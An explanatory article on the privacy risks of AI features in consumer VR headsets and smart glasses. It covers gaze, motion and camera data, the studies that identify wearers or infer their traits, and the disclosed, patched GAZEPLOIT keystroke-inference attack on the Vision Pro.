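# Privacy risks of AI features in consumer VR and XR products: what voice, camera and gaze data reveal

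## What do the AI features in headsets and smart glasses compute, and who receives the results?

Extended reality (XR) covers virtual reality (VR), which replaces the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene, and mixed and augmented reality, which add digital objects to a view of the real surroundings. Consumer XR products are either headsets or smart glasses. Headsets such as Apple's Vision Pro, Samsung's Galaxy XR and Meta's Quest 3 put displays in front of both eyes. Smart glasses look like ordinary glasses but have microphones, speakers, a connection to an AI assistant and usually a camera. Only some models have a display. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that shipments of models without a display rose 210% from 2023 to 2024 and then more than doubled in 2025.

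Headsets and smart glasses run machine-learning models, programs that have learned patterns from many examples, on what their sensors record. These models estimate where the wearer is looking and how the fingers are bent, interpret spoken commands, and locate walls and furniture. Each feature handles data in a similar way. A sensor records raw data, such as images of the eyes, frames from an outward-facing camera, or audio. A model turns the raw data into abstracted data, a smaller processed stream such as gaze direction, joint positions or facial-expression values. The platform, the company that makes the device's operating system, then decides how much of this data apps can read.

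### From sensor to output

To track the wearer's gaze, LEDs in the Vision Pro project invisible patterns onto each eye and infrared cameras record them, according to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025). Software then estimates from the images which way the eye points. A Meta white paper on the Quest Pro headset describes its eye-tracking output as "a set of numbered coordinates". Android XR, Google's operating system on the Galaxy XR, also reports whether each eye is open or shut, which reveals blinks and winks. Google's developer specification, *XR_ANDROID_eye_tracking* (2025), lists this status alongside the position and orientation of each pupil.

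Headsets use gaze as a pointer (the wearer looks at a button and pinches two fingers to press it) and to move an avatar's eyes. They also use it for foveated rendering, which saves computing work by drawing full detail only where the wearer is looking. *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) explains that human vision is sharp across only about 6 degrees around the point of gaze, so the rest of the display can be coarse without visible loss. The games company Valve credits eye-tracked foveated rendering with letting its game *Half-Life: Alyx* run on the Steam Frame headset without a PC, according to *Steam Frame Is $1059 & Comes With Standalone Half-Life* (Heaney, 2026). The technique needs fresh gaze data many times a second, and it can leak gaze even to an app that has no permission to read it.

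Face tracking works similarly. Cameras inside the headset film parts of the face, and a model converts the images into values for movements such as a raised brow or an open jaw. An avatar then copies these movements. Meta offered this on the Quest Pro as "Natural Facial Expressions" and left both it and eye tracking off by default. On Android XR, an app that requests the "front camera", which on a phone would film the user's face, gets a video of the wearer's avatar instead. Software on the headset draws that avatar from head, hand, eye and face tracking, according to a Google spokesperson's comments published by SamMobile (2025).

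Outward-facing cameras capture the wearer's hands and body. Samsung's *Galaxy XR gestures* confirms that the Galaxy XR's external cameras follow the hands and fingers so that the wearer can point at and select things. The model outputs the pose and speed of each hand joint and, on Android XR, a mesh of the hand's surface. Apple tells Vision Pro owners that an app with permission to use hand data receives the approximate size and shape of their hands as well as their movements. Meta also tracks body pose for its avatars. Meta (2025) states that the device processes the images of hands and body, while the company keeps data such as tracking quality and how long detection took.

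The same cameras, often with depth sensors, map the room. Algorithms called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) work out the device's position while building the map. Scene-understanding models then turn camera and depth data into a 3D reconstruction of the room with labelled surfaces and objects. The software needs this reconstruction to bounce a virtual ball off a real table or to warn a wearer in VR who is about to walk into the table. The Vision Pro uses its map to warn of obstacles, cast shadows and adjust sound to the room. It stores the map on the device, according to the Apple overview that 9to5Mac reproduces, and an app can read surroundings data only with the wearer's permission and only while it has the whole space to itself.

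Voice features use a small model and then a larger one. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which a very low-power chip checks the microphone signal for a wake word, the phrase that activates the assistant, while the main processor stays dormant. After a match, a larger speech model transcribes the wearer's words. A hands-free assistant therefore needs the microphone to stay on, but the device need not send anything before the match. This design does not determine what companies store afterwards.

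When a user asks about something in view ("what plant is this?"), the glasses send one or more camera frames with the request. A vision-language model, which answers text questions about images, produces the reply. Such models still need more computing power than fits in a pair of glasses, Yuan and colleagues write, so the heavy processing usually happens on the provider's cloud servers.

Timing explains much of the remaining split between what runs on the device and what runs on servers. Maynard and colleagues cite 90 frames a second as a threshold for reducing simulator sickness. That leaves about 11 milliseconds per frame, and a round trip to a distant server would often take longer, so models for gaze, face, hands and room usually run on the device. But a platform that keeps eye images on the headset may still send out the results computed from them. Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice*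 (2025) states that Quest Pro software deletes eye images after processing them. It adds that Meta's servers may process the gaze data to animate an avatar in a multiplayer session, and that crash logs sent to those servers may contain recent gaze and calibration data.

"Inference" has two meanings here. Engineers use it for running a trained model, so when Yuan and colleagues list a product's "local inference" hardware, they mean the chip in the frame. In privacy research, it means a conclusion about a person drawn from data, such as that the wearer is worried about money. A headset can run every model locally and still pass an app the data needed to draw such a conclusion.

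### Who can receive the results

*Understanding Extended Reality Technology & Data Flows*, an infographic from the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that XR devices need so much data to function safely that limiting collection is often impractical, which shifts attention to who receives the data.

*SoK*, a review of 75 publications on VR privacy by Munilla Garrido, Nair and Song, follows the data from the device to the app, from the app to a server, and from the server to other users. The hardware maker can reach the raw sensor input, while the app's developer gets processed data through the platform's programming interfaces. If an app connects people online, whoever runs the server can process the stream before relaying it, and the other users receive enough of it to see and hear the wearer's avatar. Data quality falls at each step, but even other users can observe movement,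 speech and behaviour. The review groups them with outside observers, who watch the wearer in the physical room. These descriptions assume a strong attacker, and Munilla Garrido and colleagues note that permission prompts may leave a real one with less access.

Many apps include software kits from other companies for advertising, usage statistics or voice chat. On Android, these kits generally run with the app's permissions, so a wearer who lets a game read gaze data may also have let the game's advertising kit read the data.

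The scheme of Munilla Garrido and colleagues, whose newest source dates from May 2023, has no separate place for the AI provider, the company whose model answers the wearer's questions. On Ray-Ban Meta glasses the provider is Meta. On the Galaxy XR the wearer can choose Google's Gemini or Samsung's Bixby as the voice assistant. The survey by Yuan and colleagues includes glasses from RayNeo that use Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, so the company that receives the picture may not be the one that makes the glasses. Providers also differ in how they use the data. Meta confirmed in 2024 that it would train its AI on photos that wearers share with its assistant, Android Authority reports, whereas a Samsung executive said the company does not train AI on audio, video or screen-sharing data from its new glasses. It was unclear whether this covered still images.

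### What apps can read of gaze

Many people own headsets without eye tracking, such as the Quest 3 and 3S, Meta's current models. The Quest Pro had it, but Meta's shop lists that model as no longer available. Headsets now on sale with eye tracking include the Vision Pro, the Galaxy XR and, for professional users, the Varjo XR-4. In September 2026, Valve opened reservations for the $1,059 Steam Frame, which also has eye tracking.

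Eye tracking will probably reach more buyers soon. On 23 September 2026, Meta (2026) announced its VR Glasses, a 100-gram device that the wearer controls by hand and eye tracking (Bell, 2026, *Meta VR Glasses hands-on*). They will cost about $1,300 and go on sale in 2027 (Horaczek, 2026, *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses*). But a successor to Apple's Vision Pro is unlikely before late 2028, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by MacRumors (2026, *New Vision Pro Headset*).

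What an app can learn about gaze depends on the platform:

| Product | Eye tracking | What an app can read of gaze | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Vision Pro | Yes | No continuous gaze, only the item the wearer selects | No permission on offer |
| Samsung Galaxy XR | Yes | Position and direction of each eye, open or shut | Wearer grants coarse or fine access |
| Meta Quest Pro (discontinued) | Yes | Continuous gaze coordinates in real time | Wearer turns the feature on and allows the app |
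| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | No | None | Not applicable |

Maynard and colleagues compiled a similar comparison of headsets, and the platforms' own documents support it. Apple states that it does not receive eye input or share it with apps or websites. Under this policy, as summarised in MacRumors' *Apple Shares Overview of Vision Pro's Privacy and Security Features* (2024), data about where the wearer looks before making a selection stays on the device. A shopping app on the Vision Pro can register that someone opened the page for a pair of shoes, but not that they first spent ten seconds looking at a different pair.

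Google leaves more to the wearer. Google's *Understand permissions for XR* lists separate permissions for coarse eye tracking, meant for avatars, and fine eye tracking, meant for selection and interaction. Android classes both as "dangerous", so an app has to request them while it is running. Google's specification gives no figure in degrees for either level. Google warns developers that eye-tracking data is sensitive personal information, and strongly recommends, but does not require, that any app storing or transferring it ask the user for specific acceptance.

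Unity's *Eye tracking and foveated rendering*, documentation for a widely used game engine, states that an Android app must request the fine permission before it can use foveated rendering. A studio that only wants smoother graphics therefore has to request the most precise gaze data available, and a wearer who agrees for the sake of the graphics also gives the app access to that data.

On the Quest Pro, an app receives the gaze stream if the wearer allows it. Meta requires developers to follow a data-use policy but says it does not control how a third-party app uses, stores or shares the data.

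Maynard and colleagues list the Quest Pro's gaze data as "raw", while Meta calls the same stream "abstracted" and says that apps never get raw data. Both are right, because they use "raw" differently. Meta is distinguishing gaze coordinates from the eye images they came from, while the researchers are distinguishing a continuous stream from the coarse or event-only data that other platforms supply. A wearer who reads in Meta's notice that raw data stays on the headset could easily conclude that nothing revealing leaves it, yet research on what eye movements disclose largely uses coordinate streams like these.

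Ray-Ban Meta glasses have no eye cameras, so they produce no gaze stream. They have a 12-megapixel outward camera, five microphones and a cloud assistant, and a picture taken from the wearer's face shows roughly what the wearer was facing. In September 2026 Meta added a version without the camera, the Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which still answers questions through its assistant. Heaney (2026), in *Ray-Ban Meta Audio Drops The Camera For A Lighter, Socially Acceptable Design*, expects it to meet less resistance amid a public backlash over privacy.

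### Data types and conclusions

Privacy notices and permission prompts are organized by type of data. Meta's eye-tracking notice, for example, covers eye images, calibration data, gaze coordinates, tracking-quality records and crash logs, including where each goes and how long Meta keeps it. It does not cover what an app could infer about the wearer from the coordinates. Two apps with the same permission might receive the same coordinates, one to move an avatar's eyes and the other to record which advertisements held the wearer's attention.

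The central problem with AI features in XR is less the listed data than what can be inferred from it. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, warns in its article *Understanding Extended Reality Technology & Data Flows* that organisations could use gaze and pupil data to infer a person's age, race or sexual orientation, or to attempt a diagnosis of conditions such as autism. Maynard and colleagues list earlier studies that inferred mental workload, personality traits, neurological conditions and interests from fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. All of those studies took place outside VR, but Maynard and colleagues argue that the findings carry over because the same processes of attention govern the eyes in both settings. Their argument is plausible, but it is not based on headset measurements.

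Predicting a personal characteristic from data that does not state it is called attribute inference. Recognising the same person again from a data trace without a name is re-identification. How far either is a threat depends on how often the model is right, and for that researchers often report an F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of the model's positive calls that are correct. Recall, R, is the share of true cases that it finds. The score is their harmonic mean:

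F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose 80 of 1,000 wearers have some condition, and a model flags 50 people, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Its accuracy is 95%, but a model that flagged no one would still be 92% accurate, with an F1 of 0.

Inferences can cause harm even when a system scores poorly at making them. The Future of Privacy Forum includes inaccurate inferences among the risks, since an organisation can base a decision about someone on a wrong guess.

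## What can be learned from where a wearer looks and how the wearer moves?

An app that reads gaze receives a direction for each eye dozens of times a second. Software can pick out the fixations in this stream, when the eyes rest on one spot, and the saccades, the quick jumps between them. Because the app drew the scene, it can match each fixation to the object at that spot. It can then build a record of the wearer's interest by adding up the time spent on each object and repeating the count in later sessions. A developer who wants to know which of two cars a wearer prefers could put both in a game and compare the totals.

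*Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (Bozkir, Özdel and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research from 2012 to 2022, explains why gaze data is informative. Eye movements are related to attention, perception and thinking, and people do not fully control them, so researchers regard gaze as more objective than a questionnaire. It is harder to stop glancing at something interesting than to skip a question. The survey describes an earlier study in which some participants worried that a headset would detect their attraction to someone because they could not stop looking. Pupils also widen during a difficult task, and fixations tend to last longer when a person struggles to understand something.

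People also differ in how their eyes move, whatever they are looking at, so software can recognise a person from gaze data without knowing what was on the display. *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev, 2024) attributes the individuality of gaze partly to the fixed geometry of each person's eyes and partly to the dynamics of their movements.

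### Headset evidence and desktop evidence

In *SoK: Motion Data Privacy in Extended Reality*, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of XR motion data, which they define to include eye movements. Of the 62 papers that demonstrate an attack, 49 concern recognising people, while only eight deal with demographics, eight with health and physiology, seven with mental and emotional states, and three with behaviour, intentions and preferences. Some papers fall into more than one group.

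The evidence is strongest for identifying wearers, and includes gaze experiments in headsets with thousands of people. The headset experiments on age and gender are small. Tricomi and colleagues predicted both from combined eye and body data, studying 34 people in augmented reality and 35 in virtual reality. Headset studies have also estimated mental load, including a 2019 experiment by Bozkir, Geisler and Kasneci that did so in real time from eye tracking in VR.

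The studies that privacy researchers usually cite on inferring neurological conditions and personal interests, such as those listed by Maynard and colleagues, were done without headsets. The 2026 review includes eight health papers, but that group also covers vital signs such as heart rate, so the count doesn't establish whether these inferences have been shown in headsets. Bozkir and colleagues name sexual preference among the things eye movements can disclose, but they rely on an earlier discussion of eye-tracking privacy and do not report a headset experiment.

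Desktop eye-tracking results may not fully carry over to headsets. Laboratory eye trackers produce a cleaner signal than consumer headsets, and Lohr and colleagues report a general consensus that lower sampling rates and noisier data make people harder to recognise. Bozkir and colleagues cite two tests of the HTC Vive Pro Eye headset that found average errors of 1.1 and 1.2 degrees, and the error grew in one of them when participants wore glasses. On the other hand, a VR app controls everything the wearer sees and may run for hours, while a laboratory session is usually short and uses a fixed set of images.

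### Recognising a person by gaze

Lohr and two colleagues, who all had positions at Meta's research division, ran the largest of the headset experiments. They wanted to let people unlock a headset with their eyes. They used recordings from 9,202 people in a VR headset with tracking quality equal to the Quest Pro's. In the main test, each person followed a dot that jumped around the display.

The researchers trained a neural network on 6,747 of these people and tested it on the other 2,455. The network converts a recording into 128 numbers and is trained to produce similar numbers only for recordings of the same person. To verify someone's identity, software checks whether the numbers from a new recording are close enough to the stored ones. With a threshold that let through 1 impostor in 50,000, the best version wrongly rejected 2.4% of genuine users after 20 seconds of gaze. A slightly weaker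 version rejected 4.1% after 20 seconds and 41.9% after five.

Much of this accuracy came from the geometry of the eye. The visual axis runs from the fovea, the spot on the retina with the sharpest vision, to whatever the person is looking at. The optical axis passes through the centres of the eyeball and the pupil. The angle between the two differs from person to person, and a headset measures it when the wearer calibrates the eye tracker. Lohr and colleagues compared versions by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. It fell from 3.73% with the visual axes of both eyes to 0.08% when they added the optical axes, and to 0.04% with longer training.

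If a company compared an anonymous gaze recording with those of 2,455 strangers, about 90 of them would wrongly match at an error rate of 3.73%, and about one at 0.04%. An app that receives only the direction of gaze is closer to the higher rate, although longer training might improve its results too. The platform, which calibrates the tracker, has the data needed for the lower rate.

Identifying one person among many is harder than checking a claimed identity, because each additional candidate adds another chance of a false match. Lohr and colleagues estimate that their system would do no better than chance with about 148,000 candidates. On this evidence, gaze alone could not identify one person among all the owners of a popular headset. It could still link two accounts if other information had already reduced the number of candidates.

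A gaze signature is useful for tracking only if it lasts. Lohr and colleagues tested its stability over a short interval, and an earlier study by Lohr and Komogortsev found that signatures could persist for as long as three years. Researchers can study this in headsets using GazeBaseVR, a collection of 5,020 recordings from 407 college-aged people over 26 months. Their tasks included reading, watching video and following moving targets, according to *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality* (2025).

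### What each stage of an eye tracker discloses

Most eye trackers photograph the eye through a lens. A lensless camera uses a patterned optical element instead, which makes it thinner and produces an image that nobody would recognise as an eye. In *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (September 2026), Vimalkanth and Mitra used a simulated system to test whether this protects the wearer's privacy.

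The researchers started with eye images of 36 people from OpenEDS, a public dataset, and calculated what a lensless camera would have recorded. A model then estimated gaze from these simulated recordings. At each stage, the researchers trained a separate classifier on 75 labelled frames of each person and measured how often it identified the right person in 25 further frames.

| Data available to the classifier | Correct identifications |
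|---|---|
| Original eye image | 97.7% |
| Simulated lensless recording | 96.7% |
| The gaze model's internal summary, 192 numbers | 94.3% |
| The same summary compressed to 8 numbers | 93.2% |
| 8-number summary from a separately trained gaze model | 77.5% |
| Estimated gaze direction | 72.6% |
| Remainder left over after rounding the gaze direction | 62.1% |
| Gaze direction rounded to one of 128 zones | 38.1% |
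| Random guess | 2.8% |

The lensless recording was almost as identifying as the photograph. Compression alone did little to hide identity, since eight numbers were enough to identify people 93.2% of the time. Rounding the gaze direction hid identity much better and raised the average gaze error only from 7.14 to 7.43 degrees. But a system that rounds the direction for apps and logs the remainder would still be storing identifying data. Releasing many frames also increased the risk. In a separate test, 25 rounded directions together identified people 39.9% of the time, compared with 34.0% for a single one.

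For headsets that let apps read gaze, the most relevant figure is for estimated gaze direction. A company could delete every eye image and still share gaze data that singles out most members of a small group.

This experiment does not show that the classifier would recognise the same people on another day. The dataset did not separate recording sessions, so training and test frames shared the same conditions. A classifier that used only six numbers for the position and brightness of the eye image was right 95.5% of the time, so the fit of the headset probably contributed a great deal to its accuracy. The typical person's gaze fell in only two of the 128 zones, so the gaze classifier may also have learned where each person happened to look during the recording. The experiment by Lohr and colleagues, with 2,455 test subjects, is much better evidence that gaze is individual.

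### Recognising a person by head and hand motion

Every VR headset tracks the wearer's head and hands, even without an eye tracker, and online games share these movements with other players. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is still the best-known demonstration of how well these movements identify people. It analysed about 2.7 million recordings of 55,541 people playing *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice approaching blocks in time with music. The players had chosen to upload their recordings to BeatLeader, an independent leaderboard where others can check that a score is genuine.

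For each sliced block, the researchers summarised the position and rotation of the head and both hands during the second before the cut and the second after it. They added 22 facts about the block and the cut, such as the cut's angle and accuracy, for a total of 232 numbers per block. They estimated that a single classifier for 55,000 people would need nearly 4 terabytes of memory, so they trained ten classifiers on about 5,500 players each, trained ten more after reshuffling the players, and combined the results. They used five more classifiers to distinguish players whom the others tended to confuse.

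With five minutes of training data per person, the system identified the correct player 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of motion, 73.20% from 10 seconds and 48% from two seconds. Random guessing would be right about 0.002% of the time. The researchers trained and tested on separate play sessions, almost always on different days, so the system could not identify players just by where they had been standing in a room.

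The system identified people partly by body size. Nair and colleagues calculated that features reflecting height and arm length could by themselves distinguish as many as 4,000 people. The system relied more on style of movement, which supplied 74% of the information the classifiers used. People who played more were easier to recognise. Accuracy exceeded 99.5% for players with at least 100 recordings and was much lower for those with five or fewer. The researchers attribute this to practice making a person's movements more consistent.

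The 94% figure applies to one game in which everyone repeats the same action. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that several of their features are arguably unique to *Beat Saber* and that the result may not generalise to other apps. The system could also identify only players whose motion was in its training data. *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) makes the broader objection that most earlier work had produced models specialised to a limited set of users, which leaves their practical value in doubt. The paper instead uses similarity learning, which trains a model to judge whether two recordings come from the same person. Such a model can compare people who were not in its training data, as the gaze system of Lohr and colleagues does.

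The 2026 review by Ibragimov and colleagues supports the general finding that motion identifies people, but it did not repeat the *Beat Saber* experiment. Ibragimov and colleagues report that researchers have since assembled a dataset of up to 105,000 people from recordings that users uploaded publicly. They add that a new avatar and username do not make a person anonymous, because the avatar still moves the way the person does.

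Ibragimov and colleagues' main correction is that identification accuracy depends on the number of candidates. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance with two candidates but remarkable with 55,000. The 94% that Nair and colleagues reported is therefore not equivalent to the 95% that Tricomi and colleagues reached among 30 people. Among the 134 papers, they found only one, by Lohr and colleagues, that explicitly measured how performance changes as the number of candidates grows.

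They also point out that a recognition system can easily serve another purpose. A developer can keep the same motion features and learning algorithm and replace the names in the training data with, say, genders. The system then predicts that characteristic for someone it has never recorded. Only seven of the 62 attack papers examine more than one type of inference, so there is much less evidence about how well this works.

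### Predicting characteristics from ten popular apps

The most extensive test of such predictions with ordinary apps is *VR ProfiLens* (Jarin, Figueira and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 people wearing a Quest Pro used ten popular apps from SteamVR, Valve's platform for VR on a PC. The apps included the social world *VRChat*, the flight simulator *X-Plane 11*, *Beat Saber*, and *Gorilla Tag*, in which players move around on their knuckles. Jarin and colleagues note that SteamVR apps don't need the wearer's permission to collect sensor data while running.

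The researchers modified ALVR, an open-source program that connects a headset to PC apps, to record four groups of abstracted data: body motion (the headset and both controllers), gaze, hand joints and facial expressions. Each participant contributed five to six minutes per data group in each app, three to four hours in total, and filled in a survey about health, habits and personality. The researchers kept 29 of 48 characteristics and dropped the others for reasons such as too few answers or no variation (nobody reported a physical disability, for example).

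They then cut the recordings into one-second blocks and described each block with five statistics per measurement, such as the maximum and the mean. They sorted the apps into seven groups by activity and trained separate models for each characteristic and data group. They divided the participants into five sets and tested the models on each set in turn after training on the other four. In each round, no one was in both the training and test data, because a model could otherwise recognise a participant's movements and repeat that person's survey answers.

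The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores across the seven app groups for eight of the characteristics. The last column gives a baseline calculated from the make-up of the sample, which is the F1 score of a model that always predicts the larger group, with that group as the positive class.

| Characteristic | Body motion | Hands | Face | Gaze | Always naming the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
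| Gender | 0.65–0.94 | 0.61–0.87 | 0.65–0.78 | 0.55–0.66 | 0.71 |
| Under 30, or 30 and over | 0.63–0.70 | 0.63–0.83 | 0.65–0.88 | 0.39–0.63 | 0.79 |
| Asian or other ethnicity | 0.51–0.73 | 0.61–0.80 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.42–0.69 | 0.79 |
| Physically fit | 0.65–0.86 | 0.63–0.82 | 0.45–0.65 | 0.38–0.67 | 0.67 |
| Anxiety | 0.65–0.87 | 0.54–0.82 | 0.65–0.82 | 0.51–0.66 | 0.71 |
| Stress | 0.81–0.90 | 0.72–0.90 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.46–0.69 | 0.87 |
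| Fear of heights | 0.59–0.81 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.55–0.73 | 0.37–0.62 | 0.69 |
| Organised or unorganised | 0.70–0.95 | 0.67–0.90 | 0.76–0.97 | 0.48–0.66 | 0.89 |

Jarin and colleagues summarise the results as F1 scores of up to about 0.9, though some individual scores are higher, and classify anything above 0.8 as high or very high risk. In *Beat Saber*, body motion gave the wearer's height to within 5 centimetres every time, which is unsurprising because the headset is worn on the head.

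The gender result is among the most convincing because the sample was fairly balanced, with 11 men and 9 women, and body motion scored 0.85 or more in the social, shooting, archery and rhythm apps. It also has a clear physical explanation, since the most useful feature was the maximum height of the headset, followed by others such as how far apart the controllers moved. In flight simulators, where players sit down, the score fell to 0.65 for gender and 0.44 for height. Which app a person uses therefore affects what its developer can work out, even when the data format is identical.

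Predictions of psychological characteristics depended more on movement and expression than on size. Head and controller rotation contributed most to predictions of stress and anxiety from body motion. Combining data groups improved predictions of some health characteristics. In social apps, the score for motion sickness was 0.45 from either body motion or the face alone and 0.75 from both together. Jarin and colleagues conclude that adding gaze as a third source improved results by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Their table for this combination may contain a mistake, because its scores for physical fitness are identical to those for gaze alone in all seven app groups.

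Gaze was the weakest of the four sources, but the method discarded most of what makes gaze informative. Five statistics for each second of data do not preserve the order of fixations, and the models had no information about which object the wearer was looking at. The experiment therefore shows that summary statistics of gaze reveal little about a person's characteristics, but it does not test what a developer could learn by matching fixations to products or faces, as described at the start of this section.

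The study's highest scores are less impressive because most participants gave the same answers. Models using body motion, hands or face scored 0.70 to 0.97 at predicting whether someone was organised, with one exception at 0.67. But 16 of the 20 participants called themselves organised, so always predicting that answer would score 0.89. For stress, 13 people said yes and four said no, so always predicting yes would score 0.87. If Jarin and colleagues calculated F1 for the yes answer alone, many of their models did little better than a fixed answer, and the predictions of age from body motion did worse. If they averaged the F1 of both answers, a fixed answer would score below 0.45, and most of the results for motion, hands and face would reflect a real signal. The gaze models were tested on the same lopsided groups and scored below 0.7 on both questions, which is some evidence of a real signal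 in the other data.

Having thousands of one-second blocks also does not make up for having only 20 participants. Blocks from one person resemble each other, so a model that misjudges a participant is likely to do so hundreds of times. Only four participants were disorganised, so a model of disorganised people had just those four for both training and testing. The participants were also very similar. All were between 20 and 40 and had studied or were studying computer science or electrical engineering at graduate level.

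Predictions in these tests were often scored against participants' ratings of their own fitness, concentration and openness. For stress, participants reported whether they had felt stressed during the study, so a high score does not mean that a headset can detect a long-term stress disorder. Jarin and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the possible bias in self-reports. Their results are good evidence that developers could estimate physical characteristics from the data ordinary apps receive, but weaker evidence that they could estimate health or personality.

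### Why most people flagged with a rare condition do not have it

Test groups usually contain many people with the characteristic researchers want to predict. In the study by Jarin and colleagues, for example, 45% of participants reported anxiety. Many conditions that an advertiser or insurer might care about are much rarer in the general population, so a positive result there is more likely to be wrong.

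Suppose that 2% of a headset's users have some neurological condition. A classifier analyses their gaze and motion and is right for 90% of those who have the condition and 90% of those who do not. Among 10,000 users, 200 have the condition and the classifier flags 180 of them. Of the 9,800 who do not have it, the classifier wrongly flags 980. That makes 1,160 flagged people, of whom only 180, or about 15%, have the condition. In general, if a share p of users have the condition, the classifier detects a share s of them and it correctly clears a share c of everyone else, then:

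share of flagged people who have the condition = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c))

With p = 0.02 and s = c = 0.9, this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or 0.155.

The F1 score also depends on how common the condition is. In a test group where half the people have it, this classifier's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. Among the 10,000 users, the same classifier's recall is still 0.9, but its precision is 0.155 and its F1 is 0.26. An F1 of 0.9 from a balanced laboratory sample is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would be right when it flags a customer.

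One advantage of headsets over a single medical test is that people use them repeatedly. If a second session gave an independent result with the same accuracy, about 62% of those flagged both times would have the condition. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misclassifies someone's naturally unsteady hands as a symptom will probably do so again the next day.

An advertiser can profit from the classifier even if it is wrong about most of the people it flags. Without it, the advertiser would have to show its advertisement to all 10,000 users to reach the 200 with the condition, or 50 users for each person with the condition. Using the classifier, it shows the advertisement to 1,160 users and reaches 180 of the 200, which is about six users for each. Showing an advertisement to the wrong person costs almost nothing, so the advertiser has little reason to care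 about the 980 errors.

An insurer, employer or lender that obtained the list might treat all 1,160 people as ill. The 980 without the condition could be denied insurance, a job or a loan, and they would probably not know that there was an error to correct. For the other 180, a company would have inferred a medical fact that they may not have told anyone, or may not know themselves. Advertising can also harm users directly. Jarin and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who infers that a user is afraid of heights and then shows that user a virtual fall from a building.

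## Can gaze be worked out when apps are refused access to it?

Apple has the strictest gaze policy and tells a Vision Pro app only which item the wearer selected. The operating system also runs the virtual keyboard, so apps cannot track the wearer's eyes from key to key.

The eye tracker's output affects things that other people and apps can observe. It moves the eyes of the wearer's avatar and determines which part of the display the headset draws in full detail. The head also tends to turn with the eyes, and a camera or motion sensor can follow the head without an eye tracker. Researchers have used all three as side channels, signals that leak information unintentionally, to estimate where a wearer is looking.

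### Typing recovered from an avatar's eyes

To type on a Vision Pro, the wearer can look at a key and pinch two fingers. In a video call, the other participants see the wearer's Persona, a lifelike avatar whose eyes move with the wearer's. The Persona works like an ordinary camera feed, so any app or website with camera permission can show it. Someone watching the call can therefore see the avatar's eyes move as the wearer types.

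Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack in *GAZEPLOIT*. The attacker, who could be another participant in the call or a viewer of a public livestream, needs only a recording. They install nothing on the headset and do not have to know when the victim is typing or where the virtual keyboard appears in the room. The Vision Pro shows a small green dot when the camera is in use, but another window can cover it.

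The attack first uses a model trained on photographs of real faces to estimate the avatar's gaze direction in each frame. A second model detects when the wearer is typing. During typing, the gaze stays within a small area and moves in a regular rhythm, and the wearer blinks less often. In one demonstration, the wearer blinked once in 40 seconds of typing and about once every seven seconds otherwise. Software then treats each fixation during typing as a possible keypress.

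To work out which key the wearer pressed, the software must locate the keyboard. The average gaze direction points to its centre. A keyboard is wider than it is tall, so the software takes the direction in which the gaze points are most spread out as its horizontal axis. Most typing uses keys near the edge, such as space and return, which show where the keyboard ends. The software then lays a keyboard over the fixations and ranks the most likely keys for each.

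Thirty people took part in two experiments. In the first, 23 people each joined a Zoom meeting from the headset for about 16 minutes. During the meeting they logged in to a test account, sent messages, changed a passcode, watched a video and played a game. In the second, 15 people, seven of them new, typed 15 sentences each. The software found 96.8% of the keypresses, and 85.9% of the keypresses it reported were real. The table shows how accurately it identified which key was pressed.

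| Text typed | Right key is the first guess | Right key is among the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38.7% | 92.1% |
| Passwords | 34.6% | 77.0% |
| Web and email addresses | 35.3% | 86.1% |
| Passcodes | 59.1% | 73.0% |

Press coverage used the figures in the right-hand column. MacRumors (2024), for example, reported that the researchers identified the correct letters in messages 92% of the time within five guesses. Those are five guesses for each character, not for the whole message, which makes a large difference for passwords. If each character had a 77% chance of being among its five candidates, and errors were independent, the candidates would include every character about 12% of the time for an eight-character password and about 4% of the time for a 12-character one. Participants' passwords averaged 12.4 characters.

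Wang and colleagues calculate that the attack narrows a password of 8 to 12 characters to between 390,000 and 240 million combinations. These numbers are 5⁸ and 5¹², so they apply only when every character is among the attack's five candidates for it. The attacker would also need a way to test that many passwords, and most login pages would block the attempts long before that.

The results for whole passcodes are a better measure of the risk. The software recovered 8.3% of the six-digit codes on the first attempt and 25% within 32 attempts, whereas a random first guess would be right one time in a million. Messages were easier because a dictionary could correct mistakes. Of 1,215 words whose beginning and end the software had found correctly, it identified 858, after an average of 4.3 attempts. It recovered only half of the words with double letters, because the eyes do not move between two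 presses of the same key. Accuracy rose by about 10% over a participant's first few sentences, probably because their eye movements became more regular with practice. Experienced users may therefore be easier to attack than these volunteers.

The researchers told Apple about the problem in April 2024, and Apple's security team reproduced the attack, MacRumors reported. Apple fixed it in visionOS 1.3, released on 29 July, the date of its security notice (2024). The update suspends the Persona whenever the virtual keyboard is active. Apple added the flaw to the notice on 5 September, according to the news site SecurityWeek. *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10.

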